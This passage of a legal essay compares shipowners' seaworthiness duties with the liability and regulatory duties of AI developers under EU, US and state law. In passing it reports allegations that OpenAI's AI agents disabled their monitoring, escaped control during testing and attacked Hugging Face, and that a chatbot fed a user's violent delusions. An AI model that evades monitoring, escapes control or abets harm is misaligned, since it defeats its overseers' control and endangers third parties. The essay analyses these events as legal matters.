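The defence should end once the developer knows of the misuse and can stop it. The law could follow Article 17, under which a carrier cannot rely on a listed event if the cargo owner proves that the carrier's fault contributed to it. If the developer had noticed hundreds of questions about toddlers from the clinic's account and done nothing, the patient could prove that the developer contributed to the misuse. A court could then divide the loss between the developer and the clinic.

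Patients complicate this comparison because they are neither crew nor shippers. They are like a cargo owner whose goods are lost because another shipper packed something dangerous in the same hold. As in the *Kapitan Sakharov*, the carrier may have done nothing wrong, so the cargo owner can claim only against that shipper. This is tolerable if the shipper is a solvent business, but a patient whose clinic has closed gets nothing.

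Liability is simpler when users cause their own losses. An adult who enters a false weight to get a larger dose is like a shipper who misdescribes cargo, and a court could reduce or refuse compensation. It should be more reluctant to do so for an honest mistake, because a careful developer knows that people mistype numbers.

### Software errors on autonomous ships

Maritime lawyers have begun to discuss AI errors directly, because ships may soon sail with nobody on board, monitored from an operations centre on land. Carey concludes that the conventions can accommodate such ships. The centre would probably count as part of the ship for seaworthiness purposes, and its operators as crew.

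The law is less clear when the software makes the mistake. Sir Nigel Teare, the trial judge in the *CMA CGM Libra* case, has suggested that a defect in the software would make the ship unseaworthy, and that the owner would be in breach only if it could and should have found the defect before the voyage. In his view, if the artificial intelligence made a mistake without being defective, a court might treat this as negligent navigation, as if the officer on watch had made it. The carrier could then rely on the nautical fault exception.

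Carey doubts that the exception covers a mistake by software, because it applies to the acts of masters, sailors, pilots and the carrier's servants, and software is none of these unless the law makes it a legal person. Carey would treat the mistake as a system failure, which may indicate unseaworthiness or a latent defect. This reading fits the wording better and avoids extending an exception that two later conventions have dropped.

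Teare's distinction is also hard to apply to a system that learns from data. Suppose a navigation model fails to detect a small boat once in every 100,000 encounters. Each failure looks like an isolated mistake, but the failure rate is a property of the model and existed when the ship sailed. Two experts could disagree about whether a defect or a mistake caused the same collision, and under Hague–Visby the answer might decide who pays. The Rotterdam Rules avoid most of this dispute because they have no nautical fault exception.

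A carrier might instead plead that the fault was latent. Carey finds the law unclear here, partly because marine insurers have counted only physical faults as latent defects. For systems that handle cargo, other lawyers have argued that nobody can expect a carrier to check every line of code, and that a machine-learning system may be impossible for any human to understand. On this view, the carrier has done enough if it has run diagnostic tests and kept the software updated and secure.

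That standard is sensible for the carrier, which bought the software, but it would be too easy for the developer to meet. A developer that cannot read a model's reasoning from its parameters can still test how the model behaves, and the fact that the model is hard to understand is a reason to test it more.

The company that supplies the navigation software would largely fall outside the sea conventions. Carey says it would not count as a "maritime performing party" under the Rotterdam Rules, because it serves the ship rather than the cargo. It would be neither directly liable under the Rules nor entitled to their limits on compensation. An independent operations centre can also fall outside Hague–Visby. Carey quotes Soyer and other maritime lawyers, who point out that a cargo owner might sue such a centre for negligence over a navigational mistake even though the exception protects the carrier.

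### Harm to strangers

Cargo owners accept the sea conventions' liability caps and exceptions as terms of carriage, and they can insure their goods. Even the buyer of a bill of lading chose to acquire rights under its contract.

People harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot may never have chosen to deal with its developer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman, suing as Doe, who says the chatbot worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She alleges that OpenAI called her report of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but neither followed it up nor restricted the user's account. A law modelled only on seaworthiness would give her no claim, because it would protect only people with a contract or cargo, and she had neither.

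Maritime law has different rules for harm to third parties. If a ship hits another vessel, collision law generally requires the victim to prove fault. If a tanker spills its oil, a 1992 international convention makes the owner liable without proof of fault, up to a limit and with a few exceptions. The convention also requires owners of larger tankers to carry insurance, so that money is available to compensate people on the coast.

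The seaworthiness duty can still help define what care an AI developer should take and for how long, but it gives no reason to limit that care to customers. The case for protecting strangers may even be stronger, since they had no chance to refuse the risk or to buy insurance against it.

### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets any individual who suffers certain kinds of damage from a defective product claim against its manufacturer, whether or not they bought it. The directive counts software as a product, and one of its introductory notes names developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024).

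The new directive applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, as a correction of May 2026 clarified. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A model released in November 2026 stays under the old law even if it injures someone in 2028. The new directive's articles do not state whether a large update in the meantime would bring the model under the new law.

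The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. This is much stricter than due diligence. If a developer tested its chatbot as thoroughly as any company in the industry and the chatbot still recommended a fatal dose, the developer would probably have to pay, even though a carrier that had taken equivalent care would escape liability.

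A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. They normally assess its safety as of when it went on the market, but if the manufacturer kept control after that, they assess it as of when that control ended. A hosted model stays under its developer's control until it is retired, so the safety that people are entitled to expect from it can rise for as long as it is in service. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

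A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, much as a carrier under the Hague–Visby Rules can argue that its ship was seaworthy at departure. But the directive removes this defence if the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect comes from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. For hosted models, European law in effect extends responsibility beyond release, as the Rotterdam Rules extend it throughout the voyage, but applies a stricter standard.

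Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered. It resembles the rule on latent defects but depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, including knowledge gained while the manufacturer kept control. Suppose a university laboratory has published a test that would expose the defect, but hardly any company uses it. A court applying due diligence might well excuse a developer that had not heard of the test, whereas the defence under the directive would probably fail.

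The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut each presumption. The burden of proof shifts between the parties much as it does under Article 17, except that the company cannot escape liability by proving that it took care.

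A deployer's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the injured person, although the developer may be able to recover money from another company liable for the same damage. The injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation, but a contract cannot limit it. A patient in the clinic example would therefore be better protected than the innocent cargo owner, if the chatbot itself was defective.

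The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This covers a hobbyist who releases an open-weight model, but probably not a company that publishes one to attract customers. The directive's definition of control also includes the ability to supply updates. A claimant could therefore argue that a company still controls an open-weight model if it can publish a corrected version, and the company would reply that it cannot make anyone install it. Courts have not yet decided which argument is right.

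The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A company that loses business files to a rogue AI agent cannot claim under it, and neither can a job applicant ranked too low by a biased model. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a model has been in service for eleven years and lacks a vital update, someone it injures may be too late to claim, even though the developer still controls the model.

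### National laws before the deadline

An EU directive requires governments to pass certain laws, and an injured person normally cannot rely on the directive itself against a company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws. Baird (2026) reviewed their progress in September and listed Croatia and Lithuania among those that had adopted them. Twelve others had drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had not published one.

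Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the German parliament adopted its implementing law on 8 October and that the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. If Austria misses the deadline, its courts will have to interpret existing law as closely in line with the directive as the law's wording allows.

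National laws will also differ. The directive lets a country, subject to conditions, deny companies the defence that nobody could have found the fault given the state of knowledge at the time. A developer could therefore be liable for such a fault in one country but not in another. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that draft national laws already differed on this defence, on compensation for non-material harm and on the disclosure of evidence.

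The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens asked for a new law. One Green member wanted it to cover testing and development as well. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. But the Act mainly sets safety rules for companies and does not give the job applicant or the hacked business a general right to compensation.

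### Negligence and later warnings in the United States

In an American negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take that care and so caused the harm. This burden generally does not shift to the defendant. The injured person's lawyers can obtain a company's internal documents before trial, which makes the burden somewhat easier to meet, but the process is slow and expensive.

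Many states also recognise a duty to warn after a sale. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out the usual conditions in 1998. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people who need the warning must be identifiable, probably unaware of the risk, and able to act on the warning. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

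The developer of a hosted model can easily meet these conditions because it can show every user a message the next time they open the service. For an open-weight model, a court might hold that no effective warning was possible.

A duty to warn demands less of a seller than a duty to repair. The Institute would make a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. But some states, including California, let a jury decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or modified the product. Lawyers could argue that the rules on past sales do not fit a hosted model, because the developer produces every new answer on its own computers. A wrong dose in the second year could then be a new act of negligence.

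Plaintiffs are testing these theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines negligence with strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. It also claims negligent undertaking, which requires anyone who takes on a protective task to perform it with care. A company that promises to monitor for danger may therefore owe more than one that does not. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit of 1 June that also includes negligence and strict liability claims. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, so the strict liability claims may fail even if the negligence claims succeed.

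### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

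The state bases its suit on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim depends on a contract with OpenAI or on the release of the models, so the suit avoids the gap that a duty beginning at release would leave. The state does not claim negligence, and the suit will not necessarily settle what care a developer owes after release.

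Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the business law. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of this size, though, the orders probably matter more than the penalties.

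OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Pointing to other laboratories would be a weak defence to negligence, because a whole industry can take too little care. The later measures are relevant to future court orders but do not show that OpenAI was careful in July.

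The case is at an early stage. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 23 November 2026) describes Attorney General Rob Bonta explaining the suit in a newsletter, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations since.

### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

A developer that looks for faults creates evidence that others can use against it. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own account of agents disabling their monitoring and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A company lawyer who read the complaint might advise colleagues to investigate less, or at least to write less down.

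Whether this advice makes financial sense depends on the liability rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would do $1 million of harm. A search costs $20,000 and is certain to find any such fault, and a repair costs $50,000. The expected cost of searching is $30,000, including the 20% chance of paying for a repair. If the developer doesn't search, the expected harm is $200,000.

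| Rule | Expected cost to the developer of not looking | Does looking save it money? |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for faults it knew about | $0 | No |
| Liable for all harm, and victims always win | $200,000 | Yes |
| Liable for all harm, but victims can prove only 10% of claims | $20,000 | No |

The first rule gives developers a reason not to look for faults. A rule that also covers faults the developer should have known about is better, but victims still have to show what a proper search would have found. In this example, searching for faults saves the developer money only if victims would otherwise recover more than 15% of their losses. Strict liability has the same weakness when the harm is hard to trace to the model.

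The EU's disclosure rules do not fully solve this, because a court can order a company to hand over only the evidence it has. A developer that never ran a test has no result to disclose. The presumption for technically difficult cases may help, but the claimant must still show that a defect is likely.

Sea law deals with this better by putting the burden of proof on the carrier, because a carrier with no inspection records will usually fail to show that it took care. A similar AI law would give developers a reason to keep test results and repair logs as evidence. But a developer may still prefer not to know about a fault that it cannot afford to repair.

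Some legal protection for honest investigation would help with that. American federal courts already refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that fear of liability doesn't discourage repairs. Extending this rule to all safety research would go too far, because victims often need the results to prove their claims. A legislature could instead reduce penalties for companies that report a fault promptly, while leaving victims' compensation unchanged. Withholding information also carries a risk for companies. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of doing so, and according to Xinhua the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents.

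### A collision with a fishing boat

In the following hypothetical accident, liability depends heavily on who is suing. A crewless cargo ship is carrying $2 million of rice for an importer. An AI system that runs on its developer's computers steers the ship. The system works properly at departure, but on the third day the developer installs an update that makes it mistake small wooden boats for waves. On the fifth day another customer reports a near miss. The developer schedules a repair for the following month and warns nobody.

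On the eighth day the ship hits a fishing boat, turns too late and runs onto rocks. The collision injures the fisherman and destroys the boat and a private camera. Seawater ruins the rice. The supervisor on shore could not have seen the boat in time.

Under Hague–Visby, the importer sues the carrier, which points out that the ship was fit when it left. If a court treated the software's error as negligent navigation, the carrier would probably win under the exception for such negligence. On Carey's view that exception is unavailable, and the carrier would need another, such as the one for causes without fault by the carrier or its agents. That defence would fail if the developer counted as an agent. The importer could also argue, following the *CMA CGM Libra*, that the ship was unseaworthy from the start because the carrier had no system for checking updates during the voyage. But the importer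 would have to prove that a check would have prevented the accident.

If the Rotterdam Rules were in force and applied, the importer would have a much easier case. The carrier would have no exception for navigation, and the importer could show that unfit software probably contributed to the loss. The carrier would then have to prove due diligence up to the eighth day. The developer knew about the near miss, though the carrier did not. Courts that followed the *Muncaster Castle* would probably treat the developer's carelessness as the carrier's, because maintaining the steering software is part of keeping the ship seaworthy. The carrier would pay up to the limit in the Rules and try to recover the money from the developer.

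Neither convention gives the fisherman a claim. If the developer put the software on the market in 2027 and a member state's law applied, the fisherman could claim from the developer under the EU directive for the injury and the camera. The developer could not object that the fault arose after release, because its own update caused the fault. The directive would exclude the boat if the fisherman used it only for work, and the importer could not claim for the rice.

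In American waters, the fisherman and the importer could both sue the developer for negligence, and the fisherman could include the boat in the claim. They would have to prove carelessness, but the report of the near miss would be strong evidence of it. The developer knew of a serious danger, had a list of the ships using its software and could have warned them within minutes.

| Law | Importer's claim for the rice | Fisherman's claim |
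|---|---|---|
| Hague–Visby | Against the carrier, outcome uncertain | None |
| Rotterdam | Against the carrier, probably succeeds up to the limit | None |
| EU directive | None | Against the developer for the injury and camera, without proof of carelessness |
| US negligence | Against the developer, with proof of carelessness | Against the developer for the injury, camera and boat, with proof of carelessness |

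If nobody had reported the near miss, the American claims would be much weaker. The fisherman and the importer would have to show that careful testing of the update would have revealed the fault. The fisherman's European claim would hardly change, because it depends on whether the software was safe, not on what the developer knew.

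## What regulators already require after release

The importer and the fisherman could sue only after the collision had caused them a loss. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, by making a company look for faults and by stopping a dangerous ship or product. Shipping companies have had a continuing safety duty of this kind since 1998, ten years before the United Nations adopted the Rotterdam Rules. The European Union has written similar duties for AI, although many do not apply yet, and California and New York have passed narrower ones.

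### Audits and inspections at sea

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The inquiry blamed managers on shore as well as the crew. According to the International Maritime Organization (IMO, 2018), accident investigations in this period revealed major errors by management, and its assembly called for guidelines in 1987. These led to the ISM Code, which became mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other large cargo ships in 2002.

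Under the Code, each company writes its own safety management system. The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* lists some of its contents, such as procedures for reporting accidents and breaches of the Code, preparing for emergencies and carrying out internal audits. The country whose flag the ship flies must check that the company follows its system. If it does, the company and each of its ships receive separate certificates. IMO's *2023 Guidelines on the Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2023) provide for a yearly check of the company and an intermediate check of the ship. Surveyors also examine the hull, machinery and equipment at regular intervals.

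Many flag states delegate this work to classification societies, private bodies that survey ships. Inspectors in foreign ports provide a second check. They sample a ship's condition on one day and can detain it until the owner corrects a dangerous fault. Their findings can also lead to scrutiny of the company, because the International Association of Classification Societies has procedures for auditors to follow when a port inspector finds signs that a ship's safety system has failed (IACS, 2018). European ports concentrate on ships with poor records, normally inspecting a high-risk ship about every six months and a low-risk one every two or three years.

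Tan relied on this system to argue that Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules was not needed to make carriers follow safety rules. Unlike a cargo claim, public law protects people who have no contract with the carrier, and it doesn't require anyone to trace a loss to a particular fault.

Auditors see only a small part of what a company does. An audit would probably have missed the gap in the *CMA CGM Libra*'s passage plan. The parties examined the plan in detail only because they were arguing over who should pay for the grounding.

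A legislature that wants a continuing duty for AI must also decide who should enforce it. Regulators are better placed to act before harm occurs and to protect third parties, while private claims compensate victims and can expose faults that routine inspections miss.

### Monitoring plans and incident deadlines

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must write a monitoring plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

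Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires monitoring, and Article 20 contains the main duty to act. A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Together these articles come close to Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules, because the provider must keep the system fit as well as make it fit. But they hold the provider to listed requirements instead of the carrier's standard of reasonable care.

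Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. Suppose a city uses AI software to rank emergency calls, and a caller dies after the software ranks the call low. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report the death as soon as it suspects that the software was a cause, and no later than 10 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

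After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. If the provider learned of the death on 1 March, it would have to report by 11 March, and the authority would have to act by 18 March at the latest.

The provider must tell the authorities before it investigates by altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It does not need their permission, so the rule should seldom delay an urgent rollback.

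If the hypothetical medicine chatbot counted as a medical device, its provider would report deaths and injuries under medical device law and only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties have little practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would apply the rules.

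The Commission proposed starting the rules once it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are unfinished.

The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start. Providers can design monitoring to suit their own business, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare.

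Published timelines differ on whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply, because the amendment postponed a different chapter of the Act from the one that contains them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. In a presentation on the draft amendment, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so until they apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody owes the duties. The Commission's reading is more convincing, and the final text postpones the same sections as the draft.

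### Systems already on the market

Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some systems may never be covered. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Suppose one company starts selling private employers software that ranks job applicants in November 2027, and a rival starts in January 2028. The rival must monitor its product and report serious incidents. The first company has to do neither unless it significantly changes its product's design.

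The first company is better off than a carrier under the Hague–Visby Rules whose ship has already sailed, because the carrier must meet the current standard when its next voyage starts.

The exemption even covers unsold copies. According to the preamble, once the company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same "type and model" if the design stays the same. The maritime equivalent would be letting a shipyard keep launching ships of an old design because one of them had sailed before the rules changed.

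It may be hard to decide which products are the same type and model. Ferrario imagines a vendor that offers face-recognition systems to two airports. Both systems use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the vendor calls it a different product to justify a higher price. Ferrario finds that the Act has no test of its own for deciding whether it is one. Under the transition rule, the vendor would instead want the faster system to count as the same product if only the slower one had gone on sale before the deadline.

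The ISM Code, by contrast, applied to ships regardless of when they were built. New construction rules often spare older ships because rebuilding a hull is expensive, but a company can introduce audits and accident reports without altering the ship. Similarly, a provider can start recording complaints about an old AI system without redesigning it. The exemption is therefore reasonable for rules about design and training data, but hard to justify for monitoring and incident reports. It may also discourage improvements, because a provider that makes a major safety change could lose the exemption.

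### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Reed Smith notes that formal enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Unlike older high-risk systems, these models have a deadline even if nobody changes them.

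The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a more detailed code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep gathering information about the model after release and to give independent evaluators access to it. They must update their risk report when new evidence undermines it, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

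If the risks are no longer acceptable, the code also requires the company to reduce them, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This is the closest existing rule to a continuing duty of care for the most capable models. Its main weakness is that each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although the Commission's AI Office can challenge them.

Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still owes the duties in the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing does not guarantee compliance either, since the preamble to the 2026 amendment notes that the code creates no presumption of conformity.

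The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code. It can demand information, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Like port inspectors, the office's staff can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question employees without waiting for an accident. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €5 million a day.

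Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, contains a clearer duty to repair, but only for security flaws. Its main rules apply from December 2027 and require manufacturers of software and connected devices to fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally of at least five years. This minimum stops manufacturers from avoiding the duty by promising very short support. But the law would not require anyone to correct a wrong dose that wasn't caused by a security flaw, and it generally does not cover standalone online services.

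### Reporting and acting in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Most of these duties require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

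The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result from stolen model weights or a loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk is materially greater. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody.

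The main duty to act requires a large developer to follow its own framework. This resembles the ISM Code, under which a shipping company writes a safety system and must follow it. But auditors check that system before the company receives a certificate. California lists the topics a framework must address, but it does not set a level of safety or require an outside auditor to approve the framework. A developer can therefore limit its duty by promising little.

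New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments with legislators, which replaced the prohibition with weaker duties close to California's. Even the original prohibition was a release standard, because it applied to the decision to deploy. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

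Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute that would displace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid. A federal statute could remove the state duties at once. If it created no duties of its own but left negligence claims alone, duties after release would depend more on negligence law.

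### The laws compared

| Law | Who is bound | What starts the duty | What they must do | When it ends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISM Code | Companies that operate ships | Operating the ship | Run a safety system, maintain the ship, correct failures | When the company stops operating the ship | Detention, loss of certificates, national penalties |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Putting the system on the market, once the rules apply | Monitor, correct faults, report serious incidents | End of the system's lifetime, which the Act does not define | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
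| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | Offering such a model in the EU | Assess and reduce risks, protect the model, report incidents | No stated end | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Putting the product on the market, from December 2027 | Fix security flaws | End of support, normally at least five years | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
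| California | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Training a model above the threshold | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | No stated end | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Similar to California | Similar to California, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | No stated end | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

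The ISM Code and both sets of duties in the AI Act require companies to keep looking for dangers and deal with them, which amounts to a continuing duty of care in a broad sense. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes such a duty only for security flaws. The California and New York laws mainly require reports.

The public duties can also help private claimants, because Article 72 would require many companies to create records that courts can order them to disclose under the EU's new product liability rules.

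### Small firms and paperwork

Setting up a monitoring system costs money even if a company has only ten customers, so a fixed set of duties burdens small firms most. This objection has little force against the California and New York laws, whose main duties apply only to very large developers. It is stronger against the AI Act, which has no general exemption for small providers of high-risk systems. But most AI systems are outside the high-risk rules. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would face no requirements.

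The 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had originally reserved for the very smallest. It also extends some other concessions to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Commission expected this extension to help another 8,250 companies. Small mid-caps can submit simpler technical documents, and their maximum fine is the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. For most breaches, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

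The monitoring duty varies with the technology and the risk, but not with the size of the company. A firm of five people that sells software for ranking emergency calls may need to monitor it as closely as a large competitor would. That seems right, because a caller is in equal danger whichever company made the software. The ISM Code similarly exempts cargo ships below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of the ship's size, but not small companies that operate large tankers.

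The complaint about paperwork is harder to dismiss because many American incident reports on AI medical devices are poor. A provider could also file a monitoring plan and report every incident on time, yet do little to fix the faults.

Nobody can yet measure whether this happens under the high-risk rules, because they do not yet apply. Some evidence suggests that voluntary effort is not enough. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives to use them (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It does not count those incidents, so this conclusion is expert judgement. OpenAI had reportedly made public only about a third of the testing incidents in California's complaint. If so, a wider reporting duty would have given the authorities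 new information.

Reports help only if officials have the time and skill to act on them. In 2025, the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new supervisory role, 15 of them from existing teams. Member states had to designate their authorities by August 2025, but when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed progress in summer 2026, only a limited number had told the Commission whom to contact. The Commission had also not yet published its final guidance on incident reports, which was due in August 2025.
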